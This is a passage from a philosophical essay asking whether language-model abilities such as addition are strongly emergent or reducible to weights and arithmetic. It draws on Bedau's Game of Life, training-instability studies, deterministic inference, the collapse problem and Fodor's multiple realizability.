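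| Inputs | A | B | A − 2B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0, one 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The network detects whether exactly one input is 1 if the weight is −2, and whether at least one input is 1 if the weight is −1. Someone who knows how A and B behave, but not how they connect to the output, can't tell which of these the network detects until they learn the weight, and then they can work it out in a minute.

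The nonlinearity is essential here, as Havlík says. If B could pass on negative numbers, A − 2B would always equal 2 − *x* − *y*. A single layer could compute that, and it gives 2 when both inputs are 0. But the nonlinearity doesn't make the deduction difficult.

Nobody can deduce a network's abilities from its neurons in isolation, but nobody can deduce how one of Broad's clocks behaves from its wheels in isolation either. If we include the connections and weights, we can deduce an interesting ability of at least one network, the one whose method of modular addition Nanda and colleagues explained.

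Havlík knows of attempts to explain grokking mechanistically, but he holds that a description of each neuron's activity gives no satisfactory way, even in principle, to deduce a network's ability to generalise. He may well be right in practice for large models. But his reason is their complexity, which shows only that a derivation would be long, not that it would be impossible in principle.

### Deriving a result by simulation

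Havlík supports his view by appealing to the philosopher Mark Bedau, who proposed a precise version of weak emergence in 1997. Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* defines a property that only the whole can have as weakly emergent if one can derive it from all the facts about the parts, "but only by simulation". These facts include the rule by which the parts change, the state and location of every part, and any outside influences or chance events. Simulating means applying the rule to all the parts step by step, rather than using a shortcut such as a formula that gives the state at any later time directly.

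This is narrower than weak emergence as Chalmers and Wilson define it, because a property with an easy derivation doesn't qualify.

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which takes place on an endless grid of square cells. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A living cell survives to the next step if two or three of its neighbours are alive. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Suppose that only three cells are alive at the start, in a vertical strip:

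| Cell | State now | Living neighbours | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the strip | Alive | 1 | Dead |
| Middle of the strip | Alive | 2 | Alive |
| Bottom of the strip | Alive | 1 | Dead |
| Left and right of the middle | Dead | 3 | Alive |
| Left and right of the top and bottom | Dead | 2 | Dead |
| Rows just above and below the strip | Dead | 1 or 0 | Dead |

The result is a horizontal strip of three. By the same reasoning, the next step turns it back into a vertical strip, and the two alternate forever. The strip will be vertical after a million steps because a million is even, and we can know this without calculating each step. Because this short cut exists, the behaviour isn't weakly emergent.

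Adding a living cell to the right of the top cell and another to the left of the middle one makes the R pentomino. It grows wildly and scatters debris for 1,103 steps before settling into a collection of still and blinking shapes. Bedau says the only way to find out whether it would stop growing was to run it.

That is a strong claim, because Bedau's definition concerns all the derivations that exist, not just the ones people have found. If a mathematician discovered a shortcut, the R pentomino's fate would turn out never to have been weakly emergent. If there is no shortcut, even an imaginary, enormously fast calculator would have to go through the steps. Bedau also allows for degrees of weak emergence, since some properties have shortcuts in principle that nobody can use in practice.

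The Game of Life shows that the base can fix a result even if no formula gives it. Patterns in the game can form a general-purpose computer, so no single method can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever stop growing. Yet the rule and the starting pattern determine the state of every cell at every step.

Bedau holds that weakly emergent things consist of nothing more than their parts and get all their causal powers from them. If a language model's abilities are weakly emergent in this sense, they have a reductive explanation, because a simulation derives them from the model's parts and the laws governing them without adding anything. Bedau also sees no evidence that strong emergence plays any role in contemporary science.

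One could reasonably object that a printout of billions of multiplications explains nothing. Answering that objection requires a shorter description of what the network does, but not a new fundamental property.

### Does training fit the definition?

Training looks like a good example of Bedau's weak emergence. Each update starts from the weights the previous one produced, and nobody knows how to find the final weights of a large network without training it. Havlík suggests that "realisation" is a better word than "simulation" here, since the only way to see what the network will learn is to train it.

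Bedau's basic definition doesn't fit training exactly, because it covers parts that respond only to their neighbours, and the change to a weight in training depends on the error of the whole network. But he expects people to extend the definition, and extending it to training seems natural.

An ability is much less specific than an exact set of weights, so there may be a shortcut for predicting it even if there is none for predicting the weights. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* gives a simple formula for the number of updates it takes to form induction heads, which are components that continue patterns. Using the formula doesn't require following individual weights. Doubling the number of texts in each update reduces the number of updates by about 28%, and doubling the length of the texts reduces it by about a third.

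Bedau wouldn't accept it as a short cut, however, because he requires an exact and certain derivation from facts about the parts, and the researchers fitted their formula to the results of earlier training runs. He discusses a variant of the Game of Life in which a living cell needs exactly three living neighbours to survive. Every starting pattern soon collapses into at most a few still or blinking shapes. People can rely on this, but they learned it by watching many runs, and they still have to simulate a particular pattern to find out which shapes will be left.

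If someone derived the formula for when induction heads form from the training rule, their timing would no longer count as weakly emergent. If the formula failed for larger models, the timing would be harder to predict, but it would still result from a series of training updates. Neither outcome would show that a model has a new fundamental property.

Whether an ability is weakly emergent also depends on where the derivation starts. Nobody has a shortcut from the initial weights of Nanda and colleagues' network to its ability to add, but the trigonometric identities provide one from the final weights. The ability can therefore be weakly emergent relative to the start of training but not relative to the finished network.

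### How much do tiny changes matter?

Havlík's figure of 10^(−10) comes from Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*. They trained a small network to sort photographs into ten categories. Then they trained it again, changing only one initial weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. After three passes through the data, the two networks' accuracy differed by more than 10 percentage points. By the end of training, one scored 90.0% and the other 90.12%.

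Summers and Dinneen repeated this 100 times with different tiny changes. The standard deviation of the final accuracy was 0.21 percentage points, compared with 0.23 when they replaced all the initial weights. Pairs of networks disagreed on 10.6% of the photographs after tiny changes and on 10.7% after replacing all the weights. They found similar results in a small language model.

These results support Havlík's premise about sensitivity but not his conclusion. The tiny change affected which photographs a network got wrong but hardly changed its ability to sort photographs. Sensitivity is also odd evidence that something is irreducible to the base, because if the smallest possible change to one weight makes a difference, the outcome depends very closely on the weights.

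Nonlinearity matters for this effect. When Summers and Dinneen made the same tiny changes to linear models, none of the predictions on the test photographs changed. Adding a single hidden layer was enough to make training unstable.

Training a network is less like the weather than it seems. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of image networks, slightly changing the weights of one copy and removing all other randomness. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to make the copies so different that a blend of their weights did worse than either copy. The same change had much less effect when made after only 0.5% of the training. The distance between the copies also didn't grow exponentially, whereas it would in the simplest models of systems like the weather.

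Summers and Dinneen had found that results varied nearly as much when randomness began a tenth of the way through training. The two findings may be compatible, because Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue until the end of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues made only one change to the network.

Language models also seem fairly stable overall. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new models with 14 to 410 million parameters and found that training went very similarly across random seeds, apart from some outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models' predictions first became more alike and then drifted apart. Only the larger models' predictions later became more alike again.

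Single abilities are less stable in small models, where the random seed can determine whether an ability appears at all, but researchers can sometimes find out why. In one experiment in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, a small network had to calculate each digit of its output from three of sixteen input digits. Networks with different seeds learned each output digit quite suddenly, but in different orders and at different times. When the researchers pushed the network's attention towards the right input digits, it learned the task smoothly and almost immediately, so the difficult part had evidently been finding those digits.

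### Do identical models give identical answers?

Chatbots often give different answers to the same question, mainly because they choose tokens partly at random. Turning this randomness off doesn't remove all the variation. Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines asked a Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and had it always pick the most likely token (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, and then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

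The cause was rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 is 1000, because 1004 rounds down to 1000 each time. But 1000 + (4 + 4) is 1010, because 1008 rounds up. A server handles several users' requests at once, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds. When Thinking Machines made the order independent of the number of requests, all 1,000 answers were identical.

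Other differences in how a server works can change the order. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested two widely used programs for running language models, in modes meant to prevent such variation. On one of the two models they tried, every mode still produced mismatches. They then wrote their own program and a computer-checked proof that, for a given model and set-up, its output scores depend only on the text so far. The scores matched to the last bit in all 5,488 comparisons, across seven models.

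*BlockLock* (2026) describes another way to get exact repetition, which uses standard calculation routines and always processes the same number of requests in the same layout. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) extends exact repetition to training, with routines that the company DeepSeek developed for its own models.

If the weights, input, random seed and order of arithmetic are fixed, the output is fixed too. This is good evidence for supervenience, but most believers in strong emergence already accept supervenience. Qin and colleagues also point out that a deterministic program can still give results that differ from those of the model's intended calculations.

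A better test is to use the rules for the individual operations to calculate the output independently. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that outputs repeat exactly under fixed conditions and that software on an ordinary processor can reproduce them bit for bit.

The software also runs the whole network, so a believer in strong emergence could still credit it with the same emergent power. But that power would have to change the results in exactly the same way on two very different kinds of chip. It is much simpler to suppose that the basic operations produce the output.

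### The lesson from chemistry

People have mistaken the lack of a derivation for proof that none is possible before, as Broad did with chemical compounds. Bishop recounts in *The Physics of Emergence* that quantum mechanics soon began to explain chemistry, and that in 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind all of chemistry were completely known. The only difficulty, according to Dirac, was that applying them exactly led to "equations much too complicated to be soluble".

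Dirac's remark would also describe a large language model well if one had to calculate its answers by hand. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger took a similar view of living things in the 1940s. He said that physics and chemistry obviously couldn't yet explain them, but this was no reason to doubt that they eventually would.

One successful reduction doesn't guarantee others, and Havlík questions whether the standard examples are as complete as people think. He cites philosophers who doubt that the laws of heat and pressure follow from the mechanics of molecules, because the derivations need quantities that scientists can only get from experiments or approximations. Robert Bishop and George Ellis call this reduction a "famous reductionist legend".

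Bishop describes a related problem raised by the chemist Hans Primas. Primas thought that a fundamental theory may already contain the patterns of something as complex as a flower, but that scientists can derive them only after choosing the right way to restrict the theory from many possible ones. Philip Anderson also warned that being able to reduce everything to simple laws doesn't mean being able to reconstruct the universe from them, though he accepted that those laws govern everything.

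These doubts are serious in chemistry, where the exact equations are usually too hard to solve and scientists rely on approximations. They are much less serious for a language model, because its developers have a complete list of its weights and operations, and a computer can carry out the whole calculation, including the rounding, without using any measurements of the model's abilities.

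## When is a new property simpler than a complicated law?

If engineers found a large network whose answers differed from those they calculated from its weights, and they had ruled out every fault in the chips and software, they would have to change their theory of the network. They could add an exception to the rule that its units follow, or keep the rule and add an extra property of the whole network that affects the units.

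Philosophers have discussed this choice for a century, mostly using examples of particles rather than networks. If some parts follow a law *f* in every arrangement except one, *C*, where they follow a different law, *g*, two theories can describe their behavior. The first describes only the parts and has a disjunctive (either-or) law, under which they follow *f* outside *C* and *g* inside it. The second keeps *f* everywhere but adds that parts in arrangement *C* give rise to a new property *E* of the whole, and that *E* makes up the difference between *f* and *g*.

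In an imaginary world, particles near the ground fall with an acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, except that when a thousand of them form a tight ring, each accelerates at 12. The disjunctive theory has a law of falling with an exception for tight rings. In the theory with *E*, gravity contributes 10 everywhere, and a tight ring has the further property *E*, which contributes another 2. Both theories correctly predict the acceleration of every particle, so nobody could choose between them by measuring accelerations. Anyone who prefers one has to argue that it is simpler or explains more.

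Keeping *f* everywhere is legitimate, for a reason O'Connor and Wong give when discussing John Stuart Mill in an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on emergent properties. Newton's second law, *F* = *ma*, doesn't restrict which forces count. If a basic force acted only in living things, physicists would add it to the other forces, and the law would still hold.

Neither theory gives a reductive explanation, since one adds a basic exception and the other a basic property. A reductive explanation of the ring would derive the 12 from laws that also hold outside rings. Physicists have to choose between an exception and a new property only if that derivation is impossible.

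### Pepper's objection and O'Connor's reply

In 1926 the philosopher Stephen Pepper argued that nobody ever needs a property like *E*. *Emergent Causal Laws and Physical Laws* (Dosanjh, 2020) explains his argument using a toy universe that physicists describe with four quantities, *q*, *r*, *s* and *t*. A believer in emergence adds new quantities, *a* and *b*, that appear only at a higher level. If no law connects *a* and *b* to the original four, they make no difference to what the parts do. If a law does connect them, a correct description of the parts has to include *a* and *b*, so they are physical quantities too and, in Pepper's words, "have to drop down and take their place among the lower level variables".

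Jeffrey Goldstein, who introduces a reprint of Pepper's article in *Emergence then and now*, objects that Pepper assumed his conclusion that rearranging old things can't produce anything really new. Goldstein also points out that physicists now routinely use new variables for wholes. In a piece of iron, for example, one such variable is 0 when the atoms' spins point in all directions and 1 when they all line up. But Pepper could accept this variable as useful, and it isn't basic, because physicists can calculate it from the directions of the spins.

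O'Connor and Wong think Pepper's argument fails as a claim about what exists. If *E* is real and speeds up the particles in the ring, it does so even if someone can write an accurate law that leaves it out. The argument is stronger as a challenge to our reasons for believing in *E*, since a more complicated law about the parts would fit the same observations.

O'Connor answered this in 1994 and again in 2000. According to the encyclopedia entry, he considers a fundamental account of the world unsatisfactory if it settles for such disjoint laws. When the parts' behaviour changes abruptly and systematically at a threshold that can be stated precisely for the whole, he thinks we should posit a new property to explain the change, unless giving the known basic properties more complicated dispositions produces an equally elegant theory.

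Sydney Shoemaker thinks that a theory of this last kind is always available. He would say that every particle has always been disposed to fall faster in a tight ring, but that this disposition stayed hidden because there were no tight rings. In *Kim on Emergence* (2002), he calls such hidden powers "micro-latent" and those that parts show in ordinary circumstances "micro-manifest". He describes emergent properties partly in terms of the latent powers, so he isn't using the distinction to deny emergence.

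In the entry, O'Connor and Wong say that they challenged, in their 2005 paper, the claim that Shoemaker's picture is simpler than the usual emergentist one. Their challenge is narrower than the claim that a new property is always simpler than a disjunctive law, which they don't attribute to anyone in the entry.

Silberstein (2017) argues in *Strong emergence no, contextual emergence yes* that strong emergence is possible but neither explains nor unifies anything. Whether that is true of a particular *E* depends on how many different facts *E* helps to describe.

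### Kinds of properties, laws and bits

"Simpler" can mean that a theory assumes fewer kinds of property, that it has fewer laws, or that it takes less space to write down. The two theories of the ring come out differently depending on what one counts:

| | Disjunctive law | New property *E* |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of property added | 0 | 1 |
| Basic laws | 2 (*f* and *g*), or 1 if they count as a single law | 3 (*f*, a law for when *E* arises, and a law for what it does) |
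| Laws with exceptions | 1, if *f* and *g* count as a single law | 0 |

The disjunctive theory has fewer kinds of property and fewer laws. Someone who shares O'Connor's preference must therefore care more about having laws without exceptions, or about length, than about either number.

We can measure a law's length in bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. To use invented numbers, suppose the parts depart from *f* in 20 kinds of situation, and each exception clause takes 60 bits. The disjunctive law then needs 1,200 bits for its exceptions. Now suppose a single property *E* is present in all 20 situations. Defining *E*, including when it arises, takes 150 bits. Each clause now takes only 15 bits, because it can mention *E* instead of describing a situation from scratch. The total is 150 + 20 × 15, or 450 bits.

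The saving depends on how often the theory uses *E*:

| Number of clauses | Bits without *E* | Bits with *E* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 165 |
| 3 | 180 | 195 |
| 4 | 240 | 210 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 450 |

If *E* appears in only one clause, it makes the theory longer and explains nothing. Saying that tight rings have a property that makes particles fall faster adds no information to saying that particles fall faster in tight rings. Explaining why opium makes people sleepy by its power to cause sleep fails in the same way. Silberstein's complaint is correct in such cases.

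Electric charge was a property worth adding to physics. Rubbed amber attracts scraps of paper. Physicists could have added an exception for rubbed amber to their laws of motion, but they would have needed more exceptions for lightning, currents in wires and the forces that hold atoms together. Charge accounts for all of these. So O'Connor is right that it can be reasonable to posit a new property when the alternative is a long list of exceptions. But charge belongs to electrons and protons, not only to complicated wholes, so the example also fits Pepper's view that new quantities turn out to belong to the parts.

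A more serious problem with using length to argue for *E* is that a defender of the disjunctive law can make her theory just as short. She can spend 150 bits defining an arrangement as "special" if it meets the condition under which *E* is supposed to arise, and then use that word in each of her 20 clauses. Her theory then also takes 450 bits, and it has one fewer kind of property, because "special" is only shorthand for facts about the parts. She can do this whenever the arrangement of the parts determines whether *E* is present, because the theory with *E* has to include the condition under which *E* arises, and she can use that condition as her definition.

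Shortness can therefore show that a theory needs a new word, but not that the word stands for a primitive property. For that, an emergentist would need a case where the present arrangement of the parts doesn't determine whether the system has *E*. In 2000, O'Connor came to defend this possibility, arguing that an emergent property may depend partly on earlier emergent properties, and perhaps on chance. Two systems could then be physically identical at a given moment and still differ in their emergent properties, so no definition in terms of the present parts could replace *E*. If a language model had such a property, two runs could differ even under identical conditions, but the experiments on reproducible inference found no sign of this.

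### The collapse problem

Another objection to *E* is that the parts had it all along. Elanor Taylor named this the collapse problem in 2015. Taylor (2022) illustrates it with table salt, a compound of sodium and chlorine, in *Power emergentism and the collapse problem*. Broad held that nobody could deduce from the properties of sodium and chlorine that salt dissolves in water. But one of sodium's properties is that it forms a water-soluble compound when combined with chlorine, so anyone with complete knowledge of sodium could deduce that salt dissolves.

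The same argument works against any supposedly emergent property, because the parts are always disposed to produce it when combined in the right way. For example, each weight in the largest GPT-3 model is disposed to help produce correct sums in combination with all the others. If that counts as a fact about a single weight, the ability to add is trivially reducible, but the reduction doesn't explain how the model adds.

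Taylor agrees that there is something illegitimate about this. Sodium's disposition to form soluble salt can't explain why salt is soluble, because the fact would then be explaining itself. She concludes that a property of a whole should be defined as emergent if there is no available explanation of why these parts, combined in this way, always produce it.

Fritzman (2024) points out in *Collapsing Strong Emergence's Collapse Problem* that, by this definition, a property can stop being emergent when someone explains it. Modular addition in Nanda and colleagues' small network was arguably emergent until they worked out how the network did it. Three-digit addition in GPT-3 may still be emergent, if an explanation has to be more illuminating than a record of all the model's multiplications. Taylor accepts that emergence in her sense doesn't by itself prove that anything new exists.

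Other philosophers want to save the stronger kind of emergence. Fritzman considers a reply on Broad's behalf, that people learned about sodium's disposition only by observing salt. Broad had asked what someone could deduce from sodium alone, chlorine alone and their other compounds, so he had already excluded anything learned from salt. Fritzman expects a stalemate, but the reply seems to me a good defence of Broad, because the restriction is his whole criterion and he didn't add it to escape the problem. The reply doesn't help anyone who defines emergence by causal powers, though, because powers don't depend on how people find out about them.

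Fritzman also considers whether the disposition belongs to sodium and chlorine together and to neither separately, just as Whitehead and Russell wrote *Principia Mathematica* together although neither wrote it alone. This description is sensible, but it doesn't support strong emergence, because all the weights of a model taken together, in their actual arrangement, are still the base.

Umut Baysan and Jessica Wilson defended the powers view in 2017. On that view, a strongly emergent feature has at least one power that its base lacks, so the view is threatened if the base turns out to have that power too. Taylor describes four defences they offer.

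Baysan and Wilson suggest that the base has the new power only indirectly, because it is a precondition for the feature that has the power directly. They compare this with a chain of causes, in which the last cause is more direct than the earlier ones. Taylor replies that causes in a chain differ in how close they are in time to the effect, whereas the emergent feature and its base exist at the same time. Nothing else seems to make one of them more direct than the other. I think she is right.

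A related defence is that the base has the disposition only in a "lightweight" sense. Sodium has to combine with chlorine before it can dissolve as salt, while salt can dissolve straight away. Taylor answers that the result is the same dissolving in both cases, so the base still has a power to produce it. The defence shows that the dispositions differ, but not that they differ enough for one to be fundamentally new.

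Baysan and Wilson's most promising defence concerns fundamental interactions. A dropped ball's power to fall comes from gravity, and an atom's power to bond with an electron comes from electromagnetism. In this defence, a feature is strongly emergent if it has a power that doesn't come from the known physical interactions alone. The feature can still be strongly emergent if its base has the same power, provided the base has that power only because of some further interaction.

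Taylor has two objections. The first is that powers are hard to tell apart. Diving and falling seem to be different powers, but gravity is responsible for both. The second is that the concept of strong emergence adds nothing to the distinction between physical and non-physical interactions. Neither objection seems fatal. Physicists can find out whether the known interactions are enough without counting powers, by calculating what those interactions would produce and comparing it with what happens. The second objection may be a good reason to drop the word "emergence", but an extra interaction that acted only in complex wholes would still be something new in the world, whatever it was called.

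Their remaining defence is that an emergent property belongs to a new object, such as a conscious subject, and not to the collection of parts. This separates the property from its base, but it adds a new kind of object as well as a new kind of property. Taylor calls it the least parsimonious of the four and complains that some of its supporters built it around the cases they already believed in. It is hard to see what the extra object would be in a network that does addition.

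Taylor says that her objections don't prove that the powers view fails. She also discusses Alexander Skiles's 2016 proposal to limit the base to what is essential to the parts. Forming a soluble salt, for example, may not be essential to sodium. But people who disagree about emergence may also disagree about what is essential to sodium. The matter is clearer for a weight, which is just a number at a particular place in the network, so helping to add isn't essential to it. Skiles's proposal would therefore block the trivial argument that addition is already in each weight. It would not make addition strongly emergent, because one can still calculate the sums from the weights' values and places.

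Goldstein mentions Paul Humphreys's more drastic idea that some parts fuse when they form a whole. On this view, the parts stop existing as they did before, so the whole can't be reduced to them. This doesn't describe computers, whatever its merits in physics, because engineers can read every weight from memory while a model is running.

### Must an emergent law involve a jump?

Dosanjh also thinks the collapse problem is really about laws. If a special law for complex wholes made salt soluble, sodium's disposition to form soluble salt would depend on that law too. Moving the disposition into the base would not make it ordinary physics. He needs a way to tell special laws from ordinary ones.

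Dosanjh proposes that an emergent law begins with a jump. Suppose someone slowly tightens a ring of particles, and the acceleration stays at 10 up to a certain tightness and is 12 from there on. No continuous formula can cover both sides of that boundary. A formula with a separate case for each side can, but Dosanjh notes that it needs an additional constant to mark where the change happens. If the acceleration instead rises smoothly from 10 to 12, a single continuous law covers loose and tight rings alike. He would then say that this law had always held and that physicists hadn't measured it accurately enough. He also requires a jump on every route from the simplest states to the complex ones.

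This answers Pepper only if a law with a jump in it can't be an ordinary physical law. Dosanjh admits that someone might insist it can, and says strong emergence would then be hard to defend.

His test also seems too strict, because an additional pull in tight rings could set in smoothly and still need a new basic law, as the extra force did in the imaginary water drops that gradually got stiffer. Like the appeal to fundamental interactions, his proposal usefully directs attention to whether the laws for simple systems still hold in complicated ones.

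### Could the deduction be physically impossible?

Fritzman rejects the collapse problem for a different reason. He says Taylor treats the way sodium and chlorine combine as fixed, although it varies. In 2013 researchers predicted that at pressures from 20 to 200 gigapascals the two elements would also form compounds such as NaCl₃, NaCl₇ and Na₃Cl, and they made two of these in the laboratory. Complete knowledge of sodium would have to include what it does at every pressure and temperature and in every possible combination with other things.

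Ruling out strong emergence everywhere would require such knowledge about everything. Fritzman argues that this would take more time than has passed since the Big Bang and more information than the universe contains. He cites estimates of the universe's information content from about 10^80 to 10^123 bits. He concludes that the deductions are physically impossible and that strong emergence is therefore "ubiquitous".

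The obvious objection is that Broad's criterion doesn't require anyone to be able to carry out the deduction. Fritzman answers that the relations between premises and conclusions would themselves need more information than there is. That can't be right in general, because the rules of addition determine the sum of any two whole numbers, even numbers with more digits than the universe has atoms, without the universe having to store all those sums.

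Fritzman also demands too much. He grants that the collapse may succeed in any particular case, but says it can't succeed in all of them. Whether salt is reducible doesn't depend on whether anyone has time to check every other compound. He reports a further objection from Wilson, that nobody could deduce many ordinary physical events even with the resources of the whole universe, because tiny differences in the starting conditions matter too much. Fritzman suggests that one could reply by counting all such events as strongly emergent, but then strong emergence would no longer be a sign that a theory needs a further basic property or law.

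His argument is even weaker when applied to a language model. If each weight takes 16 bits, the largest GPT-3 model has about 2.8 trillion bits of weights, which fit on an ordinary hard drive. Existing computers could calculate the model's answers to all three-digit sums. They couldn't do this for every prompt, because the model accepts up to 2,048 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000, which allows more than 10^9,600 prompts. But the same rules determine the model's answer to every prompt, whether or not anyone enters it.

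### Do language models need an exception?

For a language model, *f* consists of the ordinary rules for units, attention and choosing a token. Arrangement *C* would be the weights of a model that has just gained an ability, such as addition. An exception clause would then change what the units do if the network as a whole can add.

Developers run small and large models of the same family with essentially the same program, changing only a few settings, such as the number of layers. Neither that program nor the rule for updating the weights in training contains a clause for the moment when an ability appears. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the same rule produced both the long period of failure on unseen sums and the sudden success.

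Many networks use an either-or rule that is part of *f* rather than a disjunctive law. A unit passes on its result if the result is positive and otherwise passes on 0. This rule depends only on the unit's own inputs, and it applies in every network of that type, whether or not the network can add. Choosing the most likely token is similar. The choice switches abruptly when one token's probability overtakes another's, and this also happens in models of every size.

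Sudden jumps in test scores are also not evidence for the kind of jump Dosanjh means, which is a jump in how the most basic parts behave. If the share of correct answers suddenly rises from 8 to 80 percent while every multiplication still follows the same rule, there is no jump in his sense.

A rough comparison of two GPT-3 models shows where the complexity lies. It assumes 16 bits per weight and a short program of about 100,000 bits:

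| | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit sums right | 8% | 80% |
| Program with the rules | about 100,000 bits | about 100,000 bits |
| Exceptions for models that can add | none | none |
| Weights | about 208 billion bits | about 2.8 trillion bits |

The description of the larger model is much longer, but all the extra length is in the weights. The weights specify how the parts are arranged, and a complicated arrangement doesn't require a complicated law. Some chess positions take grandmasters hours to understand, but the rules fit on a page and stay the same throughout the game.

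Predicting every output of the model requires its weights, which already determine the sums it produces. Adding a primitive ability to add would make the theory slightly longer without improving any prediction, so length does not favor *E*. The sentence "The model can add" is much shorter than the trillions of bits in the weights, but it can replace them only for people who don't care what else the model does or which sums it gets wrong. It is still a very useful summary of the outputs, and it can serve as one without a primitive property.

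One could still believe in *E* while accepting that *f* has no exceptions. Samuel Alexander, writing in 1920, held something like this view about life and mind. According to O'Connor and Wong, he thought that a calculator of unlimited ability who knew only physics could predict where all matter would go, but not the new qualities that come with life and mind. He also wrote that an emergent quality makes its bearer a "new order of existent" with special laws, and Havlík uses a very similar phrase, "new order of existence". So Havlík may not mean that networks break the rules of arithmetic. But if *E* does not affect where matter goes, it does not affect which tokens a model prints either. There is then no exception for *E* to explain, so the argument from simplicity does not support it.

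### Looking for a configurational force

A property that did change the outputs would need something like what philosophers call a configurational force, a force that parts exert or are subject to only in certain arrangements. O'Connor and Wong quote McLaughlin's 1992 verdict that there is "not a scintilla of evidence" for strong emergence of any sort. McLaughlin's more recent argument from quantum field theory is another reason to doubt that such forces exist.

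O'Connor and Wong call his verdict overstated, or at least very misleading. They point to the physicists Robert Laughlin and David Pines, who say that a higher organising principle determines some properties of crystals. It is unclear whether Laughlin and Pines mean that basic physics leaves something out or only that nobody can do the calculation. They also say that direct predictions from quantum mechanics are practically impossible for more than about ten particles. If so, O'Connor and Wong argue, the lack of evidence shouldn't count against emergence, because nobody can test for it.

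That is a fair point about crystals but a weak one about computers. Engineers can calculate what a chip should produce, and constantly do so when testing them. They also notice small errors. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor divided certain numbers wrongly. It gave 1.33374 for 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, when the correct result is 1.33382. The cause was missing entries in a table on the chip. The error depended on the numbers being divided, not on the program running.

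Evidence for a configurational force would be a calculation that gives a different result inside a working network than on its own. To look for one, engineers could record every multiplication and addition a chip performs while a model answers 437 + 285, then have the same chip repeat them as separate calculations in shuffled order. The order within each sum would stay the same because it affects rounding. The shuffled list contains the same arithmetic but no working network, so it would lack any special power that believers in emergence attribute to the network. If the results were the same, being part of the network made no difference to them.

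They wouldn't have to repeat every operation. If the network changed one result in a million, ten million randomly chosen checks would reveal about ten changes, and the chance of missing them all would be about 1 in 20,000. A rarer effect would need more checks.

A few discrepancies in a chip's arithmetic would not be enough to justify a new property. They would also have to make correct sums more likely, have no explanation in faulty hardware or software, disappear when someone changed just enough weights to destroy the model's ability to add, and recur on chips of different designs. Wrong results that depended only on the two numbers being multiplied would point to a hardware flaw like the Pentium bug.

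If the discrepancies occurred in only one model, *E* would appear in a single clause of the law and wouldn't make it simpler. The case for *E* would be much stronger if they occurred in every network that can add, whatever its weights, and if the ability to add also changed how those networks did many other things. A law that listed all the weights of each such network as an exception could run to trillions of bits per network, while a law based on the ability to add would be short. A critic could still replace *E* with a definition of that ability in terms of what *f* alone would make the network print. But she would still need a basic law about whole networks, because the rules for single multiplications would no longer be enough.

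## Does an ability with many different mechanisms resist reduction?

Two networks may both be able to add even though their weights have almost nothing in common. Some philosophers would conclude that the ability to add doesn't reduce to weights, even if every multiplication in both networks follows the ordinary rules. They rely on multiple realizability, the possibility that different lower-level mechanisms can underlie, or "realize", the same higher-level property. Hilary Putnam brought the argument into philosophy of mind in 1967 with the example of pain, which octopuses can presumably feel although their brains are very different from human ones.

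Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, gave the argument its best-known form. Special sciences, such as economics and psychology, deal with only some of the things that physics covers. Fodor wanted to refute the idea that each of their laws matches a law of physics. If a special science has a law that S brings about T, physicists would have to find physical states P and Q that always go together with S and T, and a physical law that P brings about Q. The left-hand column shows this, and the right-hand column shows what happens if S and T have many mechanisms:

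| | One mechanism | Many mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Law of the special science | S → T | S → T |
| Bridging statements | S ↔ P | S ↔ P₁ or P₂ or … or Pₙ |
| | T ↔ Q | T ↔ Q₁ or Q₂ or … or Qₙ |
| Laws of physics | P → Q | P₁ → Q₁, P₂ → Q₂, …, Pₙ → Qₙ |

Fodor's example is Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. If silver coins and cheap alloy coins buy the same amount, people spend the alloy ones and hoard the silver. But people have paid with strings of shell beads, with dollar bills and by signing cheques, and a physical description of all these payments would be a long list of unrelated things. Fodor denies that a bridging statement linking payment to such a list is a law. He thinks that laws connect natural kinds, the categories that a science uses in its laws, and that a mixed list isn't a natural kind. It is a law that sunlight makes green plants produce carbohydrates, and another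 that friction produces heat. But it doesn't seem to be a law that sunlight on plants or friction produces carbohydrates or heat. So Gresham's law doesn't reduce to a law of physics, even if every payment has a physical description.

Fodor admits that he explains kinds by laws and laws by kinds, and that he doesn't know how to break out of this circle. His lists also differ from a disjunctive law at the fundamental level. Such a law would give the basic parts different rules in different arrangements, but the particles in beads and banknotes all follow the same rules.

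Fodor doesn't think that money has powers beyond physics. He accepts that every event is a physical event, and writes that the main point of reduction is to "explicate the physical mechanisms" behind higher-level laws. Mechanisms also explain why such laws have exceptions. If no physical law connects P₇, one of the physical states that can realize S, to any of the Qs that can realize T, then something in state S because of P₇ won't bring about T, and physicists can say why. A reductive explanation of an ability needs a mechanism in each case, not one physical kind that all the cases share, so Fodor's argument doesn't count against it.

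### Is the category too mixed to be useful?

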